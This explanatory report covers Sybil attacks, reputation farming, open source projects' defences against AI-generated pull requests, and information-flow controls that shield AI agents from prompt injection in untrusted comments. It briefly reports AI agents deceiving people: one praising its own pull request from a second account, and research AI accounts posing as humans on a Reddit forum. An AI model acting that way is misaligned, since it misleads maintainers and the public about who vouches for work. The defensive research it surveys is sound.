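Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out a gap in this result. Maximum flow stops any false account from scoring higher than the attacker could alone, but it doesn't limit how many can score that high. If F1 endorses 300 false accounts, each may receive the same score as F1, because the rule computes each score separately. Stannat and colleagues therefore ask whether the ratio of the false accounts' total score to the score the attacker earned through real work stays finite as the number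 of false accounts grows. Maximum flow fails this test, but Advogato's method avoids the problem because all accounts draw on the same flow.

The property an agent needs depends on how it uses the scores. If it picks the best-scored author when two fixes conflict, it needs a rule that prevents anyone from inflating an individual score. If it counts how many trusted accounts report a bug, the total matters more, and separate maximum-flow scores would let one attacker look like 300 witnesses. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) limits the harm each malicious user can do, without identifying them all. This guarantee is useful but applies per user, so the total harm still depends on how hard it is to create new accounts.

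### One party with many accounts

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the attack in these examples after a book about a patient with sixteen personalities. Douceur asked whether participants in a network could tell which accounts belong to separate parties without a central authority to vouch for them. The only direct proof that two accounts are separate is for them to do something that one party couldn't do alone.

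For example, each account could receive a random value *y* and have to find values *x* and *z* such that the last *n* bits of hash(*x* | *y* | *z*) are all zero. A hash gives no clue to the input behind it, so the only known way to do this is to keep guessing. Each extra bit doubles the expected work, while checking an answer takes one step. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

- An attacker with *r* times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as *r* participants.
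- If the tests don't all happen at the same time, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and create any number of accounts.
- If *q* accepted accounts can vouch for a new one, *q* colluding accounts can admit any number of others.
- If honest participants run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can show a different account to each group of *q* participants. With 100 honest participants and *q* = 10, that is ten accounts.

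To avoid all this, every participant would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test everyone at once, and the number of vouchers required would have to exceed the number of attackers in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network, and an open source community doesn't come close to meeting them.

Douceur's result doesn't apply directly to the date thread, because GitHub is a central authority. But GitHub mostly doesn't check that different accounts belong to different people, so the agent in WorkOS's test could praise its own pull request from a second account.

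### Few links between honest and false accounts

SybilGuard, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues introduced in 2006, tries to use relationships that an attacker can't create alone. Yu's *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* (2011) explains the underlying assumption that creating a thousand accounts is easy, but persuading real people to trust them takes effort. The network should therefore split into an honest region and a false region with few links between them, which Yu calls attack edges. A thousand false accounts behind ten attack edges average only 0.01 attack edges each, and an honest community shouldn't contain a large group with so few links to the rest.

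The software looks for the bridge with random walks, which move from each account to a randomly chosen friend. In a well-connected community of *n* people, the chance that a walk is at a particular person should become about proportional to that person's number of friends after a number of steps that grows roughly with log *n*. A walk of this length that starts from an honest account will probably not cross one of the few attack edges. The honest starting account also determines which side of the bridge is honest, as the pre-trusted owner does in EigenTrust.

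Even if the assumption holds, some false accounts get through. Yu reports a proof that with *g* attack edges, any defence of this kind must accept a number of false accounts at least proportional to *g*, because a small enough group looks like ordinary friends. The method can also reject honest accounts. Yu thinks most applications can tolerate losing about 20% of them. A backup network, for example, would just have 20% less storage. A software project would lose those people's bug reports, probably from the same groups each time, because contributors who mostly know each other, perhaps through a language few others in the project speak, can look very much like a false region.

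Abedelaziz Mohaisen, Aaram Yun and Yongdae Kim measured several real social networks in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010) and found that random walks took much longer to spread out than the designers of these defences had assumed. Longer walks are more likely to enter the region of false accounts.

Capable agents weaken the assumption further. Yu's attack edges represent trust between people who know each other in real life, and the software was meant to confirm each link through a separate channel. Links on GitHub come from follows, reviews and merged changes, all of which an agent can earn by being useful. Every maintainer who merged a pull request from the "Kai Gritun" agent created something close to an attack edge. If an attacker can run hundreds of such agents, the number of attack edges may grow along with the number of false accounts, so that more than a few links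 connect the false accounts to real ones.

### Raising the price of an account or a message

A project can also make false accounts and junk messages more expensive, though many existing barriers cost little to pass. In 2011, Yu put the market price for solving 1,000 CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs, at a few dollars. The University of Cambridge's Online Trust and Safety Index found that in the year to July 2025, verifying a fake account by text message cost an average of $0.26 with an American phone number and $4.93 with a Japanese one. At the American price, verifying the 300 false accounts in the example would cost $78.

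| Defence | What the attacker has to spend | What the defence doesn't limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | More accounts, or more time | Output spread across accounts or projects |
| Deposit | Money, for each bad contribution | Attackers who do good work first |
| Proof of work | Computing time | Attackers with cheap computing |
| Sender reputation | A domain name and a clean history | Accounts that send only a few messages |
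| Personhood credential | A separate person for each account | What that person's agents do |

A limit on each account does little when accounts are easy to create, since an attacker with a hundred accounts has a hundred times the allowance. A limit for each project doesn't help much either, because most of the projects that the Kai Gritun agent approached can have received only one of its pull requests. GitHub could impose a limit across all projects, but an individual maintainer can't.

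Levien proposed attaching the limit to relationships. Each person states how many messages a week they will accept from each contact, and a stranger's message has to pass through a chain of contacts with unused allowance. However many accounts an attacker opens, the total number of messages they send can't exceed the allowance on the links from real people. Levien hadn't built this system, and it would leave someone with no contacts unable to report a bug. But it suits a flood of agents better than a limit on accounts, because adding agents doesn't add allowance.

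With a deposit, an author pays a small sum and gets it back if the contribution turns out to have been made in good faith. This charges authors for bad contributions rather than for being machines, so an agent that sends good reports pays nothing. But if the project keeps the deposit whenever a report is wrong, and only 10% of newcomers' reports are right, a $10 deposit costs newcomers an average of $9 per report. Keeping it only for careless or dishonest reports is fairer, but then a maintainer has to read every report and judge the author's motives, which takes up the time the deposit was meant to save.

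Proof of work requires users to spend computing time, usually on a puzzle like Douceur's. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed it against junk email in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992). In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton found that a puzzle hard enough to stop spammers, who can use hijacked computers, would also stop many ordinary senders. In 2025, many open source sites put such puzzles in front of their pages to slow down crawlers that collect AI training data. That August, Codeberg, a non-profit site that hosts open source projects, reported that the crawlers could now solve them. The puzzle matters even less for an agent that writes a pull request, because running the model costs far more than a few seconds of hashing.

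Email providers have had more success with sender reputation. They establish which domain a message came from, then track how often recipients mark that domain's mail as spam. Since 2024, Google has told bulk senders to authenticate their mail to Gmail accounts and keep the complaint rate below 0.3%. Sender reputation works because bulk senders give providers thousands of outcomes to count. An agent that sends one careful pull request to each project gives each maintainer only one outcome, and a beta score based on one outcome is nearly useless. Projects could pool their observations, but pooling also spreads false complaints and makes a single good reputation more valuable to steal.

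Sender reputation depends on complaints, and agents also weaken this signal by writing convincing emails, which people rarely complain about. Fred Heiding and colleagues tested personalised phishing emails in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Participants clicked the link in 54% of emails that a model had researched and written on its own, the same rate as for human experts' emails, compared with 12% for ordinary spam.

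Personhood credentials let a website directly limit each person to one account. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues describe the idea in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer, perhaps a government, gives each person at most one credential, which the holder can use to prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. Two websites can't link their accounts to the same person. The issuer comes closest to the central authority that Douceur considered necessary. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that in practice, making sure each person gets only one identity takes a manual or in-person process, which may be expensive at scale, and that the issuer must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

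A credential would make it harder for the agent in the WorkOS test to praise its own work, because its operator would need a second person's credential. But people could still lend or sell theirs. A credential also doesn't show who wrote a comment, since the holder may have handed the account to an agent that writes a thousand comments a day. So a credential works best with a rate limit, which keeps one account from flooding the project, as long as the credential requirement prevents one person from getting around the limit by opening more accounts.

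Such a system also needs to accommodate honest agents. The other agent in the date thread isn't a person, but its operator could vouch for it with a credential and share one allowance across all their agents. The people running the project would then know that the agent's requests trace back to some accountable person.

### Records built in order to be abused

These defences all assume that attackers want to act badly soon. A patient attacker can instead earn a good reputation honestly and then exploit it once, a strategy called reputation farming. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, gained partly by rating each other and partly through honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

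The attack on the xz compression tool followed the same plan over a much longer time. An account called "Jia Tan" sent its first patch in October 2021. Other accounts with hardly any history then pressed the original maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer, and later added the backdoor in February 2024. The attacker gained permission by combining a real track record with what look like false accounts.

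The beta score offers almost no protection here. An account needs 18 good outcomes and no bad ones to reach 0.95, and 98 to reach 0.99. If an account at 0.99 then plants a backdoor and the project records one bad outcome, its score falls only to 0.98. Giving the backdoor a weight of 100 would lower the score to about 0.5, but only after somebody has found the backdoor.

A patient attacker behaves just like an honest contributor until the attack, so good work is no evidence of which one owns an account. Suppose that of 1,000 newcomers, 900 are unreliable, 99 are honest and good at the work, and one is a patient attacker. If we keep only the accounts with 18 good outcomes in a row, nearly all the unreliable ones are eliminated and about 100 accounts remain. Each remaining account is much more likely to be right about the next bug, but the chance that it belongs to the attacker has also risen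 from 0.1% to 1%.

This risk used to be low because building a good record took a person so long. If a useful small fix takes two hours, 98 of them take 196 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work. An agent could do the same work in a few days for the cost of running the model, and its operator could build a hundred records in parallel. If the 1,000 newcomers included ten patient attackers instead of one, the attackers would own about 9% of the accounts with perfect records.

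Two cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest that agents can already earn standing among people who don't know they are AI. In April 2025, the moderators of ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts there for several months. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and earned over 100 "deltas", points that members award to someone who has changed their mind and that the forum displays next to the author's name. The Kai Gritun agent got changes merged in 2026, and even five merges would give an account a beta score of 0.86 if the project left unanswered requests out of the calculation. Neither case shows an agent exploiting its record, but earning one is the difficult part of farming.

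An account's record can also become misleading without anyone planning to deceive. The owner may sell the account, or an agent's operator may replace the model or its instructions, while the score stays the same. A harness that knows about such a change should start a new record or at least widen the uncertainty around the old one.

Stricter scoring mostly makes attackers wait longer, so limiting what a high score allows is more useful. A good record in typo fixes shouldn't count towards changes to the build system, where a backdoor is easy to hide, and no record should let anyone skip tests or review on a change that could do serious harm. With these limits, an attacker who makes 98 useful fixes to build a reputation still has the 99th change put through the same checks as a stranger's.

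## How open source projects decide whom to trust

For decades, open source projects didn't need to score their contributors, because writing a usable patch took hours and few people would spend that long on a project they didn't understand or care about. AI has removed most of that effort, so during 2026 many projects began to set explicit rules about who may contribute and how much.

### When a patch took effort

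According to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, contributors in the days of mailing lists had to subscribe, learn the project's customs, format the patch correctly and explain why it mattered. The effort didn't guarantee good code, but it showed that the author had engaged with the project. These requirements also kept out people who could have helped, so GitHub and many projects worked to make contributing easier.

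A simple calculation shows why effort works as a filter. Suppose a contributor thinks a merged change is worth *v* hours of their time, needs *c* hours to write it, and has a probability *p* of getting it merged. Submitting it is worthwhile if

*pv* > *c*

If *v* is 10 hours and *c* is 5, only people with a better than even chance of getting their change merged will submit it. If an agent cuts *c* to six minutes, a 1% chance is enough. If a maintainer still needs an hour to review each submission, the review time per merged change rises from 2 hours to 100 for contributors who only just find it worthwhile to submit.

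Newcomers who got past this filter usually began with small fixes. As maintainers accepted more of a newcomer's work, they trusted that person with larger changes and sometimes gave them write access. A track record leads to permission only when a maintainer decides to grant it.

*Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub* (Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb, 2014) found that pull requests were more likely to be accepted when they followed good technical practice and when their author had a social connection to the maintainer who made the decision. Pull requests that attracted many comments were much less likely to be accepted, though the size of this effect varied with the author's earlier involvement in the project. The data can't show whether maintainers favoured people they knew or people whose work they knew to be good, because these were often the same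 people.

Under the old arrangement, maintainers accepted most submissions. In a 2014 study of 166,884 pull requests, Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen found that about 85% were merged.

### More submissions than reviewers

Developers merged about 25 million pull requests across GitHub in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. These counts include only accepted pull requests, so they measure how much code people are producing but not how much of it is bad.

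The most quoted estimate of how much "AI slop" (AI-generated work of low quality and little value) open source projects receive comes from a survey by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports such projects. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* puts it at 25% of incoming pull requests. Red Hat funded the survey (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report*), which drew 234 responses (Maldonado, 2026, *El 25% de los PR en el software libre son AI slop*). The largest projects reported the most slop, and their maintainers named burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). The 25% is the respondents' own estimate, and maintainers with a slop problem were probably more inclined to respond.

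### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull requests with "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam" in the title, or with similarly worded labels. They searched titles because maintainers often rename a pull request when they reject it. Raskin checked the 1,959 matches by hand and removed 173 false positives, such as those from projects where "slop" means something else. That left 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories.

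Maintainers flagged no more than five pull requests a month in the first half of 2025, but 342 of those opened in May 2026 and 335 of those opened in July. Some of this growth may come from wider use of the word "slop". But the method misses every project that rejects such work without using one of the search terms, so the count of 76 repositories is a minimum.

Of the 1,786 pull requests, 1,748 (97.9%) were closed without being merged, 11 were merged and 27 were still open. Half of those closed without a merge were closed within about six hours. Raskin and colleagues contrast the low merge rate with the 85% rate from 2014, but we can learn little from this comparison about AI-assisted work in general, because maintainers seldom merge something they have called slop.

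Flagged pull requests were small, with a median of two files and 37 changed lines. Two thirds linked to an issue. GitHub is considering letting projects require such a link, but that rule would have let most of these pull requests through. Only 14% of authors disclosed up front that they had used AI, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked.

Raskin and colleagues then read the comments on 1,779 of the pull requests (seven had disappeared from GitHub) and recorded the reasons that maintainers and bots gave for flagging or closing them. The table shows the most common reasons, along with suspected malice:

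| Reason | Maintainers | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 0 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 0 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 | 0 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 54 |
| Pointless change | 92 | 0 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 79 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 12 |
| Duplicate of another pull request | 76 | 0 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 10 |
| Didn't fix the problem | 64 | 0 |
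| Could be malicious | 3 | 0 |

Raskin and colleagues counted 439 pull requests that received no explanation, about a quarter of the total, although they write that most received none. Two projects, the machine learning library transformers and the Python library click, account for 339 of the 439. The counts also can't be complete, because the reasons add up to fewer than the number of pull requests, even though a pull request could have several.

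Even so, the author's standing rarely comes up. Maintainers and bots cited the author's profile 94 times, or in about 5% of the pull requests, usually because a new account had opened many pull requests in a short time. A bot in the transformers project looks for new accounts and for accounts that have copied an unusual number of repositories within a day. Most other reasons concern the work or the project's rules, and a maintainer could have given them without knowing who the author was. However, Raskin and colleagues warn that people may prefer to state respectable reasons. A maintainer who distrusts a new account and also finds a failing test will probably mention the test.

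### Vouching for people

Mitchell Hashimoto, the developer of the terminal program Ghostty, responded to the flood by making trust explicit. Hashimoto's tool, Vouch, appeared in February 2026. It keeps a list of people who may contribute, and as mitchellh (2026) explains in *Vouch*, it works like this:

1. The project adds Vouch to its repository and decides what requires a vouch, such as opening a pull request, opening an issue, or both.
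2. Someone with a sufficient role in the project writes "vouch" in a comment on a newcomer's issue, or "vouch" followed by a username. By default this includes people who can sort issues but can't change the code.
3. Vouch adds the username to a plain text file in the repository.
4. When anyone opens a pull request, Vouch looks up the author. It lets through bots, people with write access and anyone on the list. It can close everyone else's pull requests automatically.

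The same people can write "denounce" to block somebody. Vouch then puts a minus sign in front of the username and adds the reason, if one was given. A project can also admit everybody except people it has denounced, but this is much weaker because they can come back under a new name.

In an update, Hashimoto (mitchellh) described a later version that lets a project list in a separate file the people who may vouch. This is useful because the people who can judge newcomers aren't necessarily the people with the right to change code. The project decides everything else. Hashimoto declined to set criteria for vouching, saying "I'm not the value police for the world" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Vouch*).

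A vouch gives someone a small permission, and the grounds for it can be anything from fifty good bug reports to a friendly chat. Adding a reason to the list is optional. A vouch also isn't limited to one kind of work and doesn't expire, so someone who earned one by correcting documentation can submit a change to the login code two years later.

Vouch checks new issues and new pull requests, but not comments. If the date library adopted it, all five authors could still post in the date thread. The new account could not open a separate issue for its bug report, though, if the project required a vouch for that and nobody had given it one. (Measuring what projects lose this way is a separate matter.)

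Projects can also read each other's lists, so that a contributor whom one project trusts doesn't have to start again at the next. This saves honest people time, but it also spreads mistakes. If a project reads the lists of *n* others, and each has an independent probability *q* of having vouched for a particular attacker, the attacker gets in with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* = 1% and 20 lists, that is 18%. A real attacker would do better, since they can look for the most careless project and ask there. False denunciations spread the same way, so a user who annoyed one maintainer could be blocked from twenty projects that have never dealt with them.

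One developer has built a single index from all the public lists. According to rosslazer in *Show HN*, it gives each user a weighted score in which vouches count for more if they come from projects with many stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The plan is to let Vouch approve contributors automatically from these scores. But stars measure how popular a project is, not how carefully its maintainers vouch. The index would turn a maintainer's judgement about a person they have dealt with into something much closer to prestige. Advogato's members had already shown the danger of trusting prestige when they certified a fake Richard Stallman.

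### Limits on who can open pull requests, and how many

GitHub itself has added simpler controls. Since February 2026, a project can turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who have write access. With the second setting, everyone else can still read and comment on pull requests, according to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026).

In June, GitHub introduced a cap on how many pull requests a person without write access can have open in a repository at once. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust without giving them write access, according to GitHub's *limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026). Pull requests that an agent opens on someone's behalf count towards that person's cap.

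The cap limits how many pull requests an account can have open at once. If the cap is *K* and a pull request stays open for an average of *T* days, one account can submit at most about *K*/*T* a day. With a cap of two, a contributor could submit eight a day if each closes after six hours, but only two a week if each waits a week for review. The cap therefore slows contributors most when maintainers are furthest behind, which is sensible, but a maintainer who closes bad pull requests quickly also lets their author send more.

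A cap on pull requests per person helps more when a few people send many than when many people send a few each. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, told GitHub about enthusiastic users who each sent many nearly identical pull requests. A cap suits that problem well. In the click project, however, the 291 flagged pull requests came from 256 authors, so even a lifetime limit of one per person would have stopped only 35 of them (12%). In transformers, where 298 authors sent 454 flagged pull requests, the same limit would have stopped at most 156 (34%).

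GitHub is also looking into controls that work across repositories, since a cap in one project can't stop an account like Kai Gritun's, which sent most projects only one pull request.

Two later changes make standing relevant again. Chiang (2026) reports in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that since 29 June projects have been able to restrict issues to collaborators too, and since 28 October they have been able to exempt people from the cap automatically if their account is old enough or the project has merged enough of their pull requests. Merged work in the same project is at least a track record, though a few typo fixes may be enough to satisfy the rule. An account's age shows little beyond when it was opened, and people can buy old accounts.

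### curl ends its bug bounty

curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, had a problem with security reports before it had one with pull requests. From April 2019, it paid people who found vulnerabilities. The programme confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. But the share of reports that proved to be real vulnerabilities, once above 15%, fell below 5% in 2025. curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the payments would stop on 31 January 2026.

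Stenberg wrote in 2025 that every report took three or four people about half an hour each, and sometimes up to three hours. At half an hour per person, the team spent 10 to 13 hours reading reports for every real vulnerability when 15% of reports were real, and at least 30 to 40 hours when fewer than 5% were. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl.

The bounty ran on HackerOne, which already lowered a reporter's reputation score when a project rejected a report. Stenberg found that this only worried experienced users, because a new user could open another account the following week. Stenberg thought charging a fee for each report was no better, because it would mean handling international payments and refund disputes, and would deter some people with real findings.

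So curl changed the incentive to report. In the earlier calculation, it reduced *v*, the value of a successful submission, because it couldn't change *c*. It didn't screen people by who they were, so anyone can still send a report, and the best reporters presumably care about more than the money.

In October 2026, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that the false reports had been practically gone since spring. The decision doesn't deserve all the credit, because AI models improved a great deal over the same months and the total number of reports rose. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. If money had been the main reason people sent reports, removing it should have reduced their number.

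### Projects that don't want outside code

Some projects have decided not to accept strangers' code. SQLite, a database built into most phones, has worked this way for many years. The drawing library tldraw announced in January 2026 that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders.

tldraw's founder, Steve Ruiz, gave an unusual account of what had gone wrong in *Stay away from my trash!* (2026). Ruiz had been using an AI tool to turn hasty notes into detailed issues, and some of the details were wrong. Contributors then gave these issues to their own agents, which built what the issues described. The agents had no way to know that a well-written issue under the founder's name was a rough guess by another model. In this case the author's standing was genuine and the label was correct, and the agents would still have done better to check the claims against the code.

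The argument for refusing outside code is that an agent can now write most small fixes in minutes. Maintainers who run their own agent choose its instructions, can make it follow the project's plans, and don't need to wonder whether an unknown author understands the change. They would value a stranger's contribution for its information, such as a file that triggers a bug or an explanation of what users need. In the date thread, the new account's script would be more useful to them than a patch from the same account.

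This only works if outsiders can still report problems. A project that restricts both pull requests and issues to collaborators loses outsiders' reports as well as their code. Chiang considers restricting issues more serious, because issues are the main way for people who don't program to tell a project that something is broken.

Few well-known open source projects ban AI-written contributions outright. According to Chiang, Open Source Says No, a website that tracks such policies, listed 221 well-known projects in November 2026, and only 24 of them banned AI-generated contributions. Most of the others accept AI-assisted work on conditions, such as disclosure or a review by a person. Few people who submitted the flagged pull requests disclosed their use of AI, so a disclosure rule mainly gives maintainers a reason to close a pull request when they suspect AI was used.

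### Attacks from trusted accounts

Chiang's main argument is that all these restrictions deal with volume, while the most damaging attacks come through accounts that a project already trusts. Two cases support this.

The first is the xz backdoor, which the maintainer "Jia Tan" added after more than two years on the project. Jia Tan hid malicious code in files that looked like test data, and put the script that activated it only in the packaged releases, where people reading the public repository wouldn't see it. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual, and traced the delay to xz.

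None of the 2026 rules would have stopped this. Vouch and GitHub's cap both exempt people with write access, and a restriction to collaborators would have left Jia Tan among the few who could still contribute. A strict filter at the start might have discouraged the attacker, but Jia Tan's early patches were useful, and any reasonable maintainer would have vouched for their author. Freund found the backdoor by examining what the software did, not because he suspected its author.

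The second case, the Shai-Hulud worm, required no patience from the attacker. It spread in September 2025 through npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it used that key to release infected versions of the developer's packages, which infected other developers' computers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages.

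Unlike Jia Tan, who was hostile despite a good record, the developers whose keys the worm stole were as honest as their records suggested. Their reputations still protected nobody, because the worm needed only their keys. It helps to limit what a single key can do, for instance by making publishing keys expire within days or requiring a person to confirm each release, since better judgement about people can't solve this problem. For xz, the useful measures are a second person's approval for each release and a check that the packaged files match the public code.

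### Volume, quality and malice

Maintainers who adopt one of these rules often hope that it will solve more than one problem. Chiang gives the example of Jazzband, a group that jointly maintained Python packages and let anyone join. When it announced that it was shutting down, it linked its open membership to the question of whether it could operate safely. But a rule that reduces the number of submissions may do nothing about a hostile one, and the other way round:

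| Rule | Volume | Quality | Malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouch | Removes most strangers' submissions | Depends on who vouches and why | Stops throwaway accounts only |
| Collaborators only | Removes all outside pull requests | Leaves insiders' mistakes | Doesn't affect trusted accounts |
| Cap on open pull requests | Works if few people send many | Encourages authors to pick their best | No effect |
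| Ending a bounty | Removes reports made for money | Removes a reason to invent problems | No effect |
| Automatic tests before review | Saves time, not submissions | Catches whatever the tests cover | Catches little, since attackers can run the tests too |
| Expiring keys, second approval | No effect | Second approval may catch mistakes | Limits what one account can do |

Slop is overwhelmingly a problem of volume and quality. Maintainers suspected malice in only three of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues examined, although a skilled attacker would try to submit a pull request that didn't look like slop.

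curl's experience since the spring shows that volume can remain a problem after quality has improved. Of the 477 reports that the bounty programme received up to late 2024, about 15% were vulnerabilities, 19% were ordinary bugs and 65% were neither. In November 2026, an AI scanner produced 45 supposed vulnerabilities in curl. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg confirmed five of them and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the 45 pointed to something real. The scanner was good at finding faults and poor at judging how serious they were.

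Stenberg no longer calls AI-assisted security reports slop, because they are typically accurate, though far too long. All of the hundreds of security reports that curl received in the preceding months involved AI to some extent. Rejecting them for using AI would leave real vulnerabilities unfixed, and so would accepting reports only from trusted authors whenever a stranger's agent found a vulnerability first.

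Pull requests have gone less well. In January, Stenberg said that AI-written pull requests were no trouble for curl, since nobody had to look at one until it had passed about 200 automatic checks. By October, their number was rising steeply and their quality was mixed. Stenberg suspected that some contributors didn't understand the changes their agents had made, and in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* he announced a limit of two open pull requests per contributor, whether or not they use AI. The checks can show that the code works, but not whether the contributor can answer questions about it.

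In the second half of October, curl was receiving about ten security reports a day, and its security team, which handled them all in private, could no longer keep up. On 26 October, the project began handling vulnerabilities of low and medium severity in public and keeping only the serious ones private. People outside the team can now help check and fix the less serious ones, including people nobody has vouched for.

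## Filtering or labelling text by author

A harness that can identify a text's author can use the author's level in two ways. It can withhold text from authors below a minimum level, so that the model never reads it, or it can label all text and let the model decide how much weight to give it. Filtering works even if the model is easily misled, but it discards information that labelling would keep. Labelling works only if the model takes the labels into account. Some systems avoid this choice by letting the model read a stranger's text and restricting what the agent can do afterwards.

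### GitHub's integrity filter

Integrity filtering is part of GitHub Agentic Workflows, in which a project describes an agent's task and settings in a file and GitHub runs the agent automatically. When the agent requests issues, comments or pull requests, a gateway gives each item one of five levels. It then removes the items below the project's minimum before the model sees them. GitHub defines the levels roughly as follows:

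| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Text by owners, members, collaborators, recognised bots and users on the project's trusted list; everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Text by contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Everything else, including text by people with no history in the project |
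| Blocked | Text by users the project has blocked |

The minimum can be any level except "blocked". Public repositories start at "approved", and private ones have no filter unless somebody adds one.

In the date thread, the owner's comment is labelled "approved" and the regular contributor's fix "unapproved". The comments from the famous engineer, the new account and the other agent are all labelled "none". At the default setting, an agent reads only the owner's comment out of the five. Lowering the minimum to "unapproved" adds the fix, but the agent sees the report that the fix is incomplete only if the minimum is "none".

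A project can also raise or lower individual items. GitHub Next gives six steps, which the gateway applies in this order:

1. The author's relationship to the project sets a starting level.
2. If the author is on the list of trusted users or bots, the item rises to "approved".
3. If a maintainer has attached an approval label to the issue or pull request, it rises to "approved".
4. If a maintainer has endorsed the item with a reaction, such as a thumbs-up, it rises to "approved".
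5. If a maintainer has disapproved of it, such as with a thumbs-down, a cap applies. The cap is "none" unless the project chooses another.
6. If the project has blocked the author, the gateway removes the item whatever the earlier steps did.

For an author who isn't blocked, this comes to

*level* = min( max(*start*, *promotion*), *cap* )

where *promotion* is "approved" if any of steps 2 to 4 applies and "none" otherwise, and *cap* is "merged" unless somebody has disapproved.

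Suppose the new account opens a separate issue about the dates that are still wrong. It starts at "none", so an agent at the default setting can't see it. A maintainer who has reproduced the bug adds a thumbs-up, and the issue rises to "approved". A second maintainer distrusts the attached script and adds a thumbs-down, which sends the issue back to "none". It doesn't matter who reacted first, and ten more endorsements wouldn't help. The second maintainer has to withdraw the reaction. (Reactions count only if the project has switched this feature on.)

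A single veto is a sensible default for safety, though it lets one maintainer hide a good report from the agent. If a project sets the cap to "unapproved", the disputed issue oddly ends up at that level, one above an identical issue that nobody had reacted to.

None of the six steps depends on fame. If a maintainer endorses the famous engineer's comment, only that comment rises, and the engineer's next one starts at "none" again. Putting the engineer on the trusted list would instead raise everything they write, including comments on parts of the project they have never looked at. The filter mostly measures permission, plus the limited track record shown by GitHub's contributor labels.

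### The rules beneath the filter

The filter rests on an older method called decentralised information flow control. Every item and every agent has two labels, each of which is a set of tags. The secrecy label records where data came from, such as a particular private repository, and the integrity label records how far to trust it. Write *S* and *I* for an item's two labels, and *S*ₐ and *I*ₐ for the agent's. The agent may read the item only if

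*S* ⊆ *S*ₐ and *I* ⊇ *I*ₐ

and may write to it only if

*S* ⊇ *S*ₐ and *I* ⊆ *I*ₐ

An agent whose integrity label includes the tag "approved" can't read the new account's report, which lacks that tag. An agent without the tag can read the report but can't write to anything that requires the tag. So neither agent can carry text that nobody has vouched for into a trusted place.

A component called a guard attaches the tags using rules specific to GitHub, such as counting a collaborator's comment as approved. A second component only compares the sets of tags, without interpreting them. To add a new source, such as another company's bug tracker, developers write a new guard and leave the comparison unchanged. GitHub Next doesn't enforce the secrecy half yet, so the filter can't stop an agent from copying private text into a public issue.

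### Letting the agent read and limiting what it does

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a design developed at Microsoft that uses similar labels at a later point. The agent may read a stranger's comment, but the software marks everything derived from it as untrusted. Before each consequential action, such as sending a message or changing a file, a separate program checks the labels and blocks the action if untrusted text could have influenced the decision.

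Costa and colleagues also describe a more detailed integrity label that lists everyone who could have written a text. When an agent combines two texts, the result's label lists everyone from both, so the label on a summary of the date thread would list all five authors. A project could then allow an action only if everyone listed has permission to direct it. Their experiments used the simpler labels "trusted" and "untrusted".

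The simple version makes an agent much less useful for some jobs, because a single untrusted comment restricts what the agent can do for the rest of the run. Costa and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's older GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. Blocking actions after any untrusted text cut completed banking tasks from 99% to 38%, and chat tasks from 93% to 20%.

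FIDES recovers some of this in two ways. It stores untrusted text in a named variable, so the main model can pass the text to a tool without reading it. If the main model needs to know something about the text, a second model with no tools reads it and answers. The developer can limit that answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list. With both methods available but no limits on the answers, the agent completed 53% of banking tasks and 48% of chat tasks. No attack got past the checks, while 152 succeeded against the unprotected agent.

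Microsoft has since turned this into a product feature. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) shows an agent that sorts GitHub issues. The issue text arrives labelled untrusted, and the tool for writing files cannot run while that text is in the agent's context.

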